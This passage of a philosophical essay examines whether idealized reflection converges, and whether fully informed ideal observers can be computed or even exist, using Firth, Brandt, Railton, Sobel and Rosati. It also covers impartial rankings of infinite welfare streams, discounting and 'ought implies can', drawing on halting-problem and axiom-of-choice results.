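Armstrong argues that errors tend to end reflection too early. Someone who cares about both individual freedom and the preservation of cultures has to keep working out difficult compromises. If they abandon either value, the conflict disappears, and the lost value is unlikely to return. Suppose each stage of reflection carries a 1% chance of such a loss. The chance that both values survive is then 37% after 100 stages and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000, so more reflection would make a serious mistake almost certain.

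This kind of reflection even has a maximum number of steps, which good reflection lacks. A person who starts with ten values and resolves every conflict by permanently dropping one can do so at most nine times. The verdicts are sure to settle, but that is no reason to trust them.

Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy: reduce the errors, specify most of the values in advance, stay close to the starting point, or learn what bad endpoints look like and avoid them. Staying close is the easiest to apply, but it would have stopped a slaveholding society from reaching abolition. One commenter questioned whether there should be an endpoint at all. Values adapt to the societies people live in, so it may make more sense to ask what process of change we would prefer.

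### Acting without knowing the limit

One response is to act only where the paths agree. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can call both mistakes without choosing among the selves. An AI with enough computing power could test for agreement by simulating 1,000 randomly chosen paths for a fixed number of stages. If all of them agreed, disagreement would probably be rare at that stage. The paths might still diverge later, and someone has to choose which paths to sample from.

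People may also stop agreeing when they face the decisions that matter most. Forethought gives the example of people who value pleasure and people who value the satisfaction of preferences. Today, both groups want everyone to be healthy. With the technology to redesign minds, the first group might aim for undifferentiated bliss with hardly any preferences, and the second might see little value in that.

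Carlsmith is also willing to accept some indeterminacy. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how little hair makes someone bald, and "what I would value on reflection" may be vague in the same way. He suggests treating one's possible idealized selves as advisers and deciding how far to follow them. A person whose idealized self would resemble Voldemort can refuse that self's advice. This is an attractive way to live, but anyone who adopts it gives up the claim that unlimited reflection makes a verdict right.

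Some people argue that we should bet on convergence anyway, because if the paths don't converge, all outcomes are equally good and we lose nothing. One of Carlsmith's readers replied that people with firm convictions do have something to lose, since they might give up those convictions for the arbitrary result of one path.

We could also stop at a chosen stage. The verdict after n stages always exists and is computable in principle, but we would have to justify the choice of n, and the limit doesn't help us do that. A commenter on Armstrong's essay proposed stopping when the expected improvement from another period of reflection is too small to justify it. That is sensible, though people would have to estimate the improvement using the values they hoped to improve.

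If the limit exists but is unknown, a finite period of reflection gives evidence about it, which is stronger the faster people find decisive objections. Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that a principle has a counterexample, and that people would have a 20% chance per century of finding one if it existed. After ten centuries without one, the chance that the principle is false has fallen to about 10%. If the chance of finding a counterexample were only 1% per century, the principle would still have about a 47% chance of being false. Nobody knows the real rate, but people accepted slavery for thousands of years, which suggests that it can be low.

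If reflection does not converge to a limit, a finite period of reflection has nothing to approximate. It can still remove factual mistakes and contradictions, which is a good reason to reflect but not a rule for when to stop.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed that humanity go through a *long reflection* before making huge, irreversible decisions, such as how to use the resources of other star systems. It would begin once the risk of extinction was very low. *Long reflection* collects suggested lengths, from centuries to millions of years. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* lists the long reflection alongside coherent extrapolated volition as a candidate for the best way to reflect. The long reflection relies on real people to do the thinking, whereas Yudkowsky's AI would predict their conclusions. Real people can follow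 only one path, so they could not check whether a different order of arguments would have changed the result.

In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker (2020) doubts that humanity could eliminate the major risks before making consequential decisions, or sustain the reflection for 10,000 years without harm. Stocker also suggests that moral philosophy may need to be done within ordinary life. The economist Robin Hanson worries that people would get used to a static world of discussion. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, so it might have no last step in practice either.

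*For A Deep Reflection* proposes a much shorter version. It argues that AI-assisted reflection might achieve more in a few years than people could in 1,000, and that a society that skips this step may spread its worst mistakes across the galaxy, as earlier societies would have spread slavery. It adds that anyone who doubts more reflection would help should probably want less than we have now. The argument does not depend on reflection having a limit. But faster thinking only brings people to a given stage sooner, so if their views diverge as they reflect, that will happen sooner too.

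A commenter on that essay objected that long chains of reasoning accumulate errors unless people test them against experience, and that humanity might die out while it waits. The commenter would rather reflect and expand at the same time. This seems reasonable for reversible steps. Putnam's result implies that if a verdict eventually settles, a society that acts on its latest verdict makes only finitely many mistakes. It can repair the reversible ones, but one irreversible mistake, such as filling other star systems with minds that turn out to suffer, could outweigh everything it later gets right.

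## The fully informed observer

Some philosophers hold that things are made right or good by the responses of an imagined judge who already has all the information that reflection could use. Because this view doesn't describe a process of reflection, its defenders don't have to decide when reflection should stop, but they do have to say what the judge knows and whether one mind could know it.

### Three versions

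Roderick Firth gave the best-known version in 1952. On his account, calling an act right means that any *ideal observer* would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes Firth's remark that any plausible description of this observer will be "a partial description of God". The observer's knowledge leaves out ethical facts, because otherwise the definition would be circular. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, stresses that acts are right because the observer would approve of them, so the observer isn't detecting a rightness that is already there.

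Richard Brandt's 1979 version concerns desires. The judge is the person herself, after what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy. She repeatedly and vividly pictures the relevant available information, and nobody may sway her with prestige, rewards or words like "good". A desire is rational if it would survive this process or result from it. Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, objects that a desire can survive just because it is hard to change. If an alcoholic's craving persists despite every fact about the harm drinking has done him, it counts as rational. Brandt noticed that some deeply ingrained desires would pass the test, and he accepted this result.

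*Moral Realism* (Railton 1986) replaces the judge's own desires with advice. Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill, craves milk, but he is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him. The switch to advice matters because information changes what people need. In an essay on LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up the times. A fully informed version already knows the times and has no wish to look.

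| | Firth's observer | Brandt's informed person | Railton's advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows | every non-ethical fact | the relevant information available | all facts and laws bearing on the person and their circumstances |
| Feels and reasons | with vivid imagination, impartially, calmly and consistently, but otherwise like a normal person | with the person's own desires, after repeated vivid exposure to the facts | as the person would with unlimited imagination and no errors about means to ends |
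| Determines | what is right | which desires are rational | what is good for the person |

Railton also defines the right act as the one it would be rational to approve of, given full and vivid information, if the interests of everyone affected counted equally.

### A judge who knows which programs halt

gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, points out that an ethical agent may have to deal with a bomb that goes off if a certain program halts. The example leads to a proof that no algorithm computes the verdicts of a judge like Firth's:

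1. Take any program P. A clinic can switch on a heater for its patients, but the heater's computer runs P and will set off a bomb under the city if P ever stops.
2. The observer knows whether P will ever stop.
3. The observer approves of switching on the heater if P runs forever, and disapproves if P stops.
4. An algorithm that took the text of P and returned the observer's verdict would therefore solve the halting problem.

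The proof assumes that the heater can run forever with unlimited memory, and that the bomb is as bad in a trillion years as it is tomorrow. The proof doesn't depend on how much the observer knows about anything else. A one-line program could compute the verdicts of an omniscient observer who disapproved of every act.

The heater verdicts are still limit computable, since one can approve until P stops, but the verdicts in some other cases are not. Suppose a woman has promised to give a friend her savings if a particular statement of arithmetic is true. An observer who knows all mathematical truths approves of the payment only if the statement is true, and no algorithm, even one that can keep revising its guesses, ends up right about every statement of arithmetic.

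If only events within a fixed distance and the next thousand years matter, the heater verdicts become computable, because we can run P for a thousand years' worth of steps and see whether it stops. At a billion steps a second, that is about 3 × 10^19 steps, and a computer a thousand times faster than the heater's would need a year. A version of Turing's argument shows that no general shortcut exists. A real act also affects people and weather, which are far harder to simulate than P.

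The promise is a harder case because the payment happens tomorrow, but whether it is right depends on a mathematical fact, which has no date. To make such verdicts computable, one must also limit which mathematical facts can matter or how long the statements can be. If their length is limited, there are only finitely many cases, and a table could list the verdict for each.

Firth needs the unlimited reading because his observer knows every non-ethical fact and his definition sets no date after which harm stops counting. Restricting the observer to relevant facts would raise much the same difficulty that Baker, in *Deliberators Must Be Imperfect*, identifies for theories that derive reasons from an ideal agent's choices. Those choices are supposed to explain which facts are relevant, so restricting the agent to relevant facts would be circular.

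Railton's account of a person's good usually needs only the bounded reading, since what Lonnie should drink depends on the next few days. But some people want humanity to flourish forever, and Railton's definition of rightness counts everyone affected, no matter how far in the future they live. Brandt needs neither reading, because nobody knows in general which programs halt. On his account, though, what is rational to want depends on the date. Before anyone knew that radium was dangerous, it could have been rational to want a radium tonic. According to *Against utilitarianism*, the philosopher Don Loeb objected that tying the relevant information to the science of the person's day makes the account implausibly relative.

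Since the halting problem arises for any theory whose verdicts depend on what programs eventually do, gwern concludes that we shouldn't require an ethical judge to be free of error. That is sensible if the judge is estimating what is right. Firth can't accept it, because in his theory the observer's reactions make acts right, so there is no separate fact about rightness for the observer to get wrong.

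Kawall replies that we can often predict the observer's reactions without sharing its knowledge, just as we can predict a bat's behaviour without being able to echolocate. We have no reason to think that the observer's view of a white lie depends on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, though in principle it could. This is a fair answer for most everyday acts, but the distant effects of a decision are harder to dismiss than the weather on another planet.

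### Lives that one mind may be unable to hold

David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubted that a fully informed judge is possible. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's article, gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life from the inside, one must already be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could fully appreciate both would need to be so changeable that they would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

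In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable. He starts from the claim that some lives can be known only by living them. If the advisor lives them one after another and remembers each, memories of the earlier lives change what the later ones are like. For example, someone who remembers decades of luxury can't find out what village life is like for a person who has known nothing else.

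The advisor could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. crazy88 and the co-author set out the problems Sobel finds with this:

- The advisor looks back on each life from an outlook that nobody living it had, and may misjudge it.
- The return of so many memories might drive the advisor insane.
- After such heights of experience, the advisor might think the actual person better off dead, as we might think of ourselves after severe brain damage.

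Sobel also objects that a person's outlook changes over time, with or without amnesia. The informed version of a woman at 20 may give different advice from the informed version of her at 60, and choosing one of them seems arbitrary.

*Against utilitarianism* describes a thesis in which Anton Tupa replies that an advisor can judge a life without taking up its viewpoint, because knowing what something is like isn't evaluative in any important sense. This seems too strong for pain or grief, which are bad largely because of how they feel. Stephen Campbell proposes that the advisor compare lives two at a time and accept a ranking that is accurate but not perfectly precise. That helps if the advisor's memories are slightly distorted, but not if the advisor can't appreciate one of the lives at all.

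Another reply is to use several judges. In the *parliamentary model*, which crazy88 and the co-author adapt from Nick Bostrom, many versions of a person develop along different paths, then vote and trade with each other. Like Ku's program, which combines a person's possible futures, the model doesn't need a single mind to hold the experience of every life. But no member can compare all the lives, and the result depends on which versions are included. They defend the model only as a way for an AI to estimate what someone values. They accept that this lack of experience might be fatal to a definition of value, which has to give a plausible answer in every case.

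Railton may be able to do without the advisor. He holds that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances, and that the advisor only identifies those facts. He suggests that with a general theory of how desires change with beliefs, one could work from those facts directly. Nobody has such a theory, but this is the most promising reply, because it doesn't require anyone to live two incompatible lives.

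Rosati also objects that people may have no reason to care what their advisor wants. A woman without empathy may be unmoved by what an empathetic version of herself wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants her to. She thinks full information accounts also neglect people's ideals about who to become. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that such ideals are already part of what motivates a person.

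An imaginary device that could answer every halting question would overcome the halting argument, but it might not overcome these objections. An uncomputable verdict function still has a correct value in every case, so the device would give the right verdict on the heater. If no possible advisor could appreciate both of two lives, there may be no verdict for any device to find or approximate. Rosati's difficulty doesn't depend on the number of lives, since it arises with only two, and unlimited time would be enough to study any finite number.

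### Omniscience and deliberation

Baker argues that an omniscient judge would be unable to make up its mind:

1. Nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to do something if they are already certain, from evidence other than their own deliberation, that they will do it.
2. An omniscient agent is certain, from such evidence, of everything it will do.
3. A perfectly rational agent must be able to deliberate about something.
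4. So no agent can be both omniscient and perfectly rational.

One might reply that the agent knows what it will do because it has decided. Baker answers that it would also know from the state of its brain and the laws of psychology, which leaves nothing to decide. Another reply is that people sensibly deliberate about things they will probably fail to do, such as finishing an essay on time. But they aren't certain they will fail, whereas an omniscient agent is certain of what it will do.

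Baker directs this argument at theories that explain all reasons for action, such as Michael Smith's, and leaves open whether a version of it works against Firth and Railton. Firth's definition may already be safe from it. On his theory, "the observer would approve of this act" means the same as "this act is right", which states an ethical fact, and the observer's knowledge excludes ethical facts. So the observer needn't know its own reaction in advance. Railton could make a similar exception for the advisor's own advice, though "full information" would then mean a little less than it seems to.

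### Why two facts can be worse than one

A judge can move further from the right verdict by learning something true. So if a fully informed judge is out of reach, we can't assume that a better informed one is closer to the ideal, even if a person's actual wants are, as Railton says, "better or worse approximations" of what is best for that person.

Suppose a woman is ill and, though nobody knows it yet, carries three genetic markers, A, B and C. Doctors have operated on 420 patients with the same illness. The 200 with no markers each lost a year of life. The 150 with exactly one marker (50 for each) gained a year, the 60 with exactly two (20 for each pair) lost a year, and the 10 with all three gained a year. A judge who reasons perfectly from these records reaches the following verdicts about her:

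| What the judge knows | Matching patients | Average effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her markers | 420 | −0.24 years | don't operate |
| She has A | 100 | +0.20 years | operate |
| She has A and B | 30 | −0.33 years | don't operate |
| She has A, B and C | 10 | +1 year | operate |

The verdict reverses with each fact the judge learns. A judge who knows one fact reaches the right verdict, then reaches the wrong one after learning a second, without making any mistake in reasoning. This happens whatever order the judge learns about the markers in. Railton grants that working out what the advisor would want, one new belief at a time, may require that the order of learning not affect the final result. This case meets that requirement, and the better informed judge still does worse.

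More information does help on average. Without testing for markers, surgeons who applied this reasoning to another 420 patients like these would operate on nobody and gain nothing. They would gain 20 years in total by testing for A, 60 by testing for A and B, and 160 by testing for all three. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone who maximizes expected value. So a better informed judge is a better choice on average, even though its judgment about a particular woman may be further from the truth.

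Good's proof assumes that the judge's goal stays the same, but in Brandt's and Railton's theories, information can change what the judge wants. The proof doesn't cover a judge who simply follows her desires as they change. It covers her only if she treats what she would want with full information as a fixed target and has sensible probabilities for what that is.

Partial information gives a true approximation when we can limit how much the missing facts could change the verdict. If an operation is ahead by five years of life, and the three remaining facts can each shift the balance by at most one year, they cannot reverse the verdict. In the example, the last marker alone shifts the average by a year and a third, so a lead of a third of a year means little. Railton offers a more general reason for hope, since he thinks people's desires tend to become more similar as their beliefs do. If small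 differences in information always made small differences in desire, a nearly fully informed judge would be nearly right. But Railton's examples are large differences in career and style of life, and a single fact, such as that a glass contains bleach, can completely reverse a desire.

Yudkowsky, commenting on the essay by crazy88 and a co-author, compares the problem to chess. Telling a programmer to make "good moves" is useless, but defining a good move as one that leads to a win gives the program something to approximate. He thinks fully informed judges are attractive for the same reason, since an AI could add its own knowledge to a model of a person and run the model for longer. But a chess program that looks three moves ahead may reject a sacrifice that a weaker program plays by chance and that a deeper search would show to be winning. Programmers can tell that deeper search usually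 helps because they can count wins, but nobody has a comparable score for moral judges.

### Settling for a reasonable amount of information

Some philosophers prefer a less demanding standard. Ben-Moshe argues that Firth's observer is so remote from human life that we can't tell how it would react or why its reactions should matter to us. He prefers Adam Smith's *impartial spectator*, whom people imagine by drawing on their experience of judging others and being judged. The standard is attainable because people construct the spectator by correcting for missing facts and personal interest. A spectator formed in a slaveholding society might at first weigh only the interests of slaveholders. Ben-Moshe thinks that applying the same impartiality without arbitrary limits leads to a spectator who weighs everyone's interests and therefore condemns slavery.

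Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account based on everything a person is capable of knowing. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) instead limits the advice to what the informed self can reasonably want. Suppose a man's informed self converts to a religion, and the information permits but doesn't require the conversion. The informed self can't reasonably want the actual man to convert, because it couldn't justify the change to him or to anyone he has reason to trust. Shemmer admits that this account conflicts with ordinary intuitions about what is good for people.

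Sobel's later work gives the modest view some support. David Enoch had asked why anyone who thinks that desires create value should bother to improve them. He compared this to cleaning a watch, which would be pointless if the time depended on what the watch showed. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replies that information shows people what their options would really be like, much as cleansing the palate helps someone find out which ice cream they prefer. This is a good reason to learn what an operation or a career involves, but not to require knowledge of every program and planet.

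The modest standard has a problem in cases like the sick woman's. If doctors can test only for A and B, the best verdict anyone can reach is not to operate. Suppose a new test then reveals C. A defender of the modest standard can say that the right verdict has changed, even though the woman is just as she was before. Or they can say that the first verdict was reasonable but wrong, in which case they are judging it by what a better informed observer would say.

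## Ranking infinite futures impartially

A short definition determines an ideal observer's verdict on the heater, although nobody can compute that verdict. Mathematicians have proved that complete and impartial rankings of infinite futures exist, but also that nobody can even describe one.

A *welfare stream* x = (x₁, x₂, x₃, …) lists how well off each generation is in a future without end, here on a scale from 0 to 1. A utilitarian can't just compare totals. If every generation has 1, the total is infinite, but it is also infinite if every generation has ½, which is plainly worse. Economists have therefore looked for rankings of streams that meet two requirements:

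- **Strong Pareto.** If no generation is worse off in x than in y, and at least one is better off, then x is better.
- **Finite anonymity.** If two generations exchange welfare levels, the stream becomes neither better nor worse. The same then holds for any finite number of exchanges.

The second requirement expresses impartiality between earlier and later people. Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that favouring earlier generations comes "merely from the weakness of the imagination". Only finitely many exchanges are allowed, because infinitely many at once can turn (1, 0, 1, 0, …) into (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), which is better by strong Pareto.

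### A ranking that exists but has no description

Peter Diamond showed in 1965 that no complete ranking with both properties is continuous, meaning that tiny changes to everyone's welfare never abruptly change a stream's position. In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra dropped continuity and proved that there is still no numerical measure, that is, no way to give every stream a number so that better streams get higher numbers. This holds even if welfare has only two levels, 0 and 1. Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020), in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*, extend the argument to a weaker form of Pareto. In its simplest form it runs like this:

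1. List all the fractions between 0 and 1 as q₁, q₂, q₃, … For each real number r between 0 and 1, let x(r) be the stream in which generation n has 1 if qₙ is below r, and 0 otherwise.
2. Let z(r) be the same stream with one more generation raised from 0 to 1. It is better than x(r), so a numerical measure would leave a gap between their scores.
3. If s is larger than r, infinitely many generations have 1 in x(s) but 0 in x(r). So x(s) is better than z(r), after one exchange if necessary, and the gap for s lies above the gap for r.
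4. Every gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps share one. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so the measure can't exist.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking exists. He first ranked the pairs that the two requirements settle, counting x as better than y if finitely many exchanges turn x into a stream that beats y by strong Pareto. He then applied a lemma that extends any partial ranking to a complete one. The usual proof of the lemma relies on the axiom of choice, so it shows that the remaining pairs can be ranked but doesn't give a rule for ranking them.

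*Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (Zame 2007) shows that nobody can supply the missing rule. The proof is easiest to follow with two welfare levels. A fair coin toss for each generation determines its level in stream x, and separate tosses do the same for stream y. The proof then supposes that "x is better than y" has some probability.

1. By symmetry, "y is better than x" has the same probability.
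2. Making the same finite exchanges in both streams changes neither verdict. By a standard theorem, the probability of such an event is either 0 or 1. Both verdicts can't have probability 1, so both have probability 0, and x and y are almost certainly equally good.
3. Some particular stream z is therefore exactly as good as almost every random stream.
4. Now reverse the first coin of x. The result is also a random stream, so it is almost certainly as good as z, and hence as good as x. But the two differ only in the first generation, so by strong Pareto one of them is better.

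The contradiction means that "x is better than y" has no probability. Mathematicians call the set of pairs for which it is true *non-measurable*. Proving that non-measurable sets exist takes more than the weak form of the axiom of choice that suffices for almost all of economics. Zame shows that even with the full axiom, no explicit definition can be proved to pick out a ranking with both properties. *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2010) reaches a similar conclusion using a *non-Ramsey set*, which is a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and some outside it.

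Zame also claimed that every impartial ranking leaves almost all pairs tied or unranked. In a correction with the same title as Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen show that this claim is false, though the paper's main theorems stand. The second step above is valid only when both verdicts have probabilities. The counterexample, also in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams* (2025), adapts Svensson's ranking so that two streams tie only if finite exchanges turn one into the other. So a complete impartial ranking can favour one stream in almost every pair, although nobody can say which one.

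### How this differs from being uncomputable

A device that answered every halting question could decide the heater case, but it would not help with infinite streams, because nobody can specify which ranking it should use. Many rankings meet the two requirements. Some put (1, 0, 1, 0, …) above (0, 1, 0, 1, …), some put it below, and some treat the two streams as equal.

One could try to settle such cases by comparing running totals. Here the first stream is ahead by 1 after every odd-numbered generation and level after every even-numbered one, so the ranking depends on which dates count. An *ultrafilter* is, roughly, a consistent way of deciding whether each possible set of dates counts. If the odd dates count, the first stream is better, and if the even dates count, the streams tie. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, explains that the ultrafilters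 needed here are non-constructible. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) considers using them to give each stream an infinite number as its total, and calls the resulting complete rankings "ineffable" and "arbitrary".

An ultrafilter is sufficient but not necessary for some impartial rankings. Serafin (2024), in *On Strongly Equitable Social Welfare Orders Without the Axiom of Choice*, considers complete rankings that satisfy finite anonymity and a second rule: when the interests of two generations conflict, the ranking gives priority to the generation that is worse off under both options. The existence of such a ranking implies that non-measurable sets exist, but not that ultrafilters of this kind do.

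Part of the difficulty comes from the number of streams. If we consider only streams that a program can generate, we can list the programs and go through the pairs of streams in order. Whenever the two requirements and all earlier placements don't settle how a pair ranks, we place the stream listed first higher. This defines a complete ranking with both properties, without the axiom of choice. However, the ranking is uncomputable, and how it orders the unsettled pairs depends on the order of the list, which has no moral significance.

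### Leaving some pairs unranked

Lauwers prefers to give up completeness, arguing that only rankings people can write down belong in a debate about policy. The best-known partial ranking is *overtaking*. In one version, stream x is better than stream y if, from some date on, x's running total stays ahead of y's by at least some fixed amount. The streams are equally good if the difference between their running totals shrinks to zero.

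Overtaking has both properties and ranks many pairs that strong Pareto and exchanges don't. But it can't rank (½, 0, 1, 0, 1, …) against (0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …), because the stream with the larger total so far changes with every generation. For two random streams of coin tosses, the larger total almost certainly keeps switching between streams forever, so overtaking ranks almost none of these pairs. Other partial rankings do no better if they are regular enough for their verdicts to have probabilities, since the first two steps of Zame's proof also apply to them. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020), in *Social Welfare Relations and Irregular Sets*, prove a similar result that measures the size of a set by topology instead of probability.

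This is less serious than it sounds, because different policies give generations different odds of flourishing. If each generation flourishes with probability 0.51 under one policy and 0.50 under another, the first almost certainly overtakes the second.

A partial ranking with an explicit definition can still be uncomputable. Suppose every generation in one stream has utility ½, while every generation in a second stream has utility 1 until a machine M halts and 0 from then on. If M never halts, the second stream is better. If M halts after a million generations, the first stream's total equals the second's after two million generations and exceeds it from then on, so the first is better. An algorithm that could compare all streams of this kind from their programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

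These verdicts are at least limit computable, because one can favour the second stream until M halts. Other verdicts are not even limit computable. If x leads y by ½ but briefly loses that lead each time a machine prints something, then x overtakes y only if the machine prints finitely often, and no algorithm's guesses about whether it does will settle on the right answer for every machine.

Overtaking also depends on the order in which one counts people. Suppose that 99 of every 100 people flourish in future A, and only the remaining one flourishes in future B. Overtaking favours A. But infinitely many people flourish in each future, so one can reorder the same people to list 99 who flourish in B for each one who flourishes in A, and overtaking then favours B. Time provides a natural order for generations, but infinitely many people living at once have no such order.

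In *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, Goodman and Lederman (2024) therefore require that a comparison of two futures stay the same when people, even infinitely many, trade places in both at once. Together with strong Pareto, this requirement rules out every complete ranking, with or without the axiom of choice. Suppose there are two separate infinite groups, A and B, and only A flourishes in one future and only B in the other.

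1. If the groups trade places, the two futures trade places as well, so neither can be better.
2. Suppose they are equally good. Now make one member of A worse off in A's future. By strong Pareto, B's future is better than the result.
3. But B can also trade places with the rest of A, which would make B's future worse than the result. So the futures are not equally good either, and have to remain unranked.

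Goodman and Lederman also describe a ranking that adds up each person's gain or loss in moving from one future to another. If the sum is the same in every order of adding and isn't negative, the second future is at least as good as the first. They prove that, when welfare is measured in whole numbers, no ranking compares more pairs of futures while satisfying their form of impartiality, strong Pareto and three further conditions, two of them about lotteries. But this ranking leaves unranked a policy that helps 99% of people forever and harms 1% forever.

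Comparing long-run averages would rank that policy, given an order in time. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (2025) studies this approach, which violates strong Pareto because a million years of misery would not change the average of an endless future.

### Discounting

*Discounting* gives each generation d times the weight of the one before, where d is a *discount factor* such as the 90% a year in the earlier sum over an endless future. If a program generates the stream, the stream's discounted value is computable to any precision. The first 917 generations determine the value to within 0.01 when d = 0.99, and the first 11,508 do when d = 0.999. The number needed grows without bound as d approaches 1. Whether two streams have exactly equal value remains undecidable, as it was for the water pumps.

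With a discount factor of d = 0.99, a future at ½ forever is worth 50. The other stream is worth more than 50 if the machine M runs for at least 69 generations, so simulating M for 69 steps settles the comparison. Discounting makes the comparison computable, but it does so by ranking 69 flourishing generations followed by nothing forever above an endless future at ½.

A discount factor d closer to 1 doesn't remove this bias. In an example from Lauwers, people can cut a forest sustainably, which gives every generation 0.25. Alternatively, the first n generations can hold back and get 0.1 each, the next n can cut at full rate and get 1 each, and all later generations get nothing. Discounting ranks destroying the forest above sustainable cutting both at d = 0.99, where the best n is 79, and at d = 0.999, where it is 798. Raising d towards 1 delays the destruction but doesn't change this ranking.

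The choice of discount factor also matters a great deal. According to figures Lauwers cites, a dollar invested today must return about $16 in 200 years to be worthwhile if the factor is 0.9862, and about $206 if it is 0.9737. After a thousand years, the required returns are about $1.1 million and $372 billion.

Economists have defended discounting. Tjalling Koopmans proved that five conditions, including continuity, lead to ranking futures by a discounted sum. Discounting denies distant generations a permanently higher standard of living, but Koopmans called this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin", since providing it would require much lower consumption today. Kenneth Arrow pointed out that without discounting, an investment with endless benefits outweighs any finite loss, so the present generation might have to sacrifice almost everything. This is a serious objection to undiscounted totals,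 but a theory can meet it by limiting what morality requires of any one generation, without counting later people for less.

### Weakening Pareto or anonymity

The remaining option is to keep completeness and weaken one of the two requirements. If finite anonymity stays, the outcome depends on which improvements have to count. Dubey and colleagues summarize results up to 2020, and Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, add the case in the last two rows:

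| Nobody loses, and the gainers are | Possible welfare levels | Numerical measure? | Explicit ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least one generation | two or more | no | no |
| infinitely many generations | two or more | no | no |
| a share of generations that keeps returning above some positive level | two or more | no | no |
| a share of generations that stays above some positive level | finitely many | yes | yes |
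| all but finitely many generations | no copy of the integers | yes | yes |
| all but finitely many generations | a copy of the integers | no | no |

A set of levels contains a copy of the integers if some of its members are ordered like …, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, …, with no lowest or highest. The full scale from 0 to 1 contains one, but no finite scale does. If there is a smallest difference in welfare that matters, finitely many levels may be enough, and the fourth row is then the best result available. Its measure has to ignore some improvements, including some that benefit infinitely many generations, because the second row rules out a measure that counts them all.

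If welfare comes in levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, an older and simpler solution is to rank streams by their worst-off generation. Dubey and Laguzzi (2020) note in *Paretian Social Welfare Relations and Baire Property* that this is enough if a stream doesn't have to count as better unless every generation gains. The 2026 measure is finer. It counts the generations at level 1, and the stream with fewer is better. If the counts are equal and finite, it goes on to level 2, and so on. If both streams have infinitely many generations at level 1, they tie. A future in which everyone is at level 1 is then as good as one in which 99 of every 100 generations are at level 10 and the other is at level 1. One generation at level 1 is also enough to make a future worse than one in which everyone is at level 2, even if all the other generations are at level 1,000.

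A ranking can keep strong Pareto if it gives up anonymity. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity*, describe a complete ranking that satisfies strong Pareto and favours the worse-off generation in Serafin's sense. It works if every set of welfare levels has a lowest member. Comparing two streams starts with finding the first generation that is at the lowest level in only one of them, and that stream ranks lower. If there is no such generation, the check is repeated with a cutoff one level higher. So (2, 1, 2, 2, …) beats (1, 2, 2, 2, …) only because its worse-off generation comes later. This bias is much smaller than discounting, since time matters only when both streams have someone at the same lowest level.

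The same work shows that an explicit ranking does not guarantee an explicit numerical measure. With seven welfare levels, Dubey and Laguzzi give a formula for a measure that favours the worse-off. With eight levels, such a measure still exists but is non-constructible, even though the ranking just described remains explicit.

### Whether only finite futures matter

We can avoid ranking infinite futures only if we are certain that humanity will die out eventually. If every future is certain to end and contains the same people, adding up their welfare is as easy as adding up the values of a division of goods. But if there is even a 1% chance of an endless future in which everyone has a welfare of at least ½, the expected total is infinite, whatever happens in the other 99% of cases.

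A constant risk of extinction would make the expected total finite. If humanity has a 1% chance of dying out after each generation, the expected total is the same as it would be with a discount factor of 0.99. Later people then count for less only because they may never exist, which is not a bias against them. However, the risk may fall over time. If it is 50% for this generation, 25% for the next, and keeps halving, humanity has about a 29% chance of surviving forever, so the expected total could still be infinite.

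It is also enough to make the weaker assumption that each choice affects only finitely many people, even if infinitely many exist. The gains and losses then have a finite sum, and both overtaking and Goodman and Lederman's ranking settle every comparison. The assumption is plausible for dividing an inheritance or choosing a hospital treatment, if one ignores remote side effects. It is much less plausible for using up a forest or risking human survival, which could affect everyone who would have lived afterwards.

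## Whether a standard that no one can compute can be the right one

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so that nobody has a duty to be in two places at once. This principle seems to count against every moral standard whose verdicts nobody can work out. The argument goes as follows:

1. If someone ought to do something, they can do it.
2. People and machines have limited time and memory.
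3. Some theories require us to perform whichever act has a certain property, such as the best consequences, even when finding that act would take more computation than anyone can carry out.
4. So we can't do what these theories require, and it isn't true that we ought to.

The word "can" has two meanings here. Suppose a child is trapped in a bank vault with a six-digit code, and a clerk who doesn't know the code has one attempt. She can open the vault in the sense that she is able to enter the right digits, but she can't open it at will, because she would need luck. In the first sense of "can", the conclusion doesn't follow, because the clinic's staff are able to switch on the heater or leave it off, and one of these acts is right. In the second sense, the conclusion follows but the first premise is doubtful, because if the clerk enters the wrong code, we might still say that she should have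 entered a different one, even though we wouldn't blame her.

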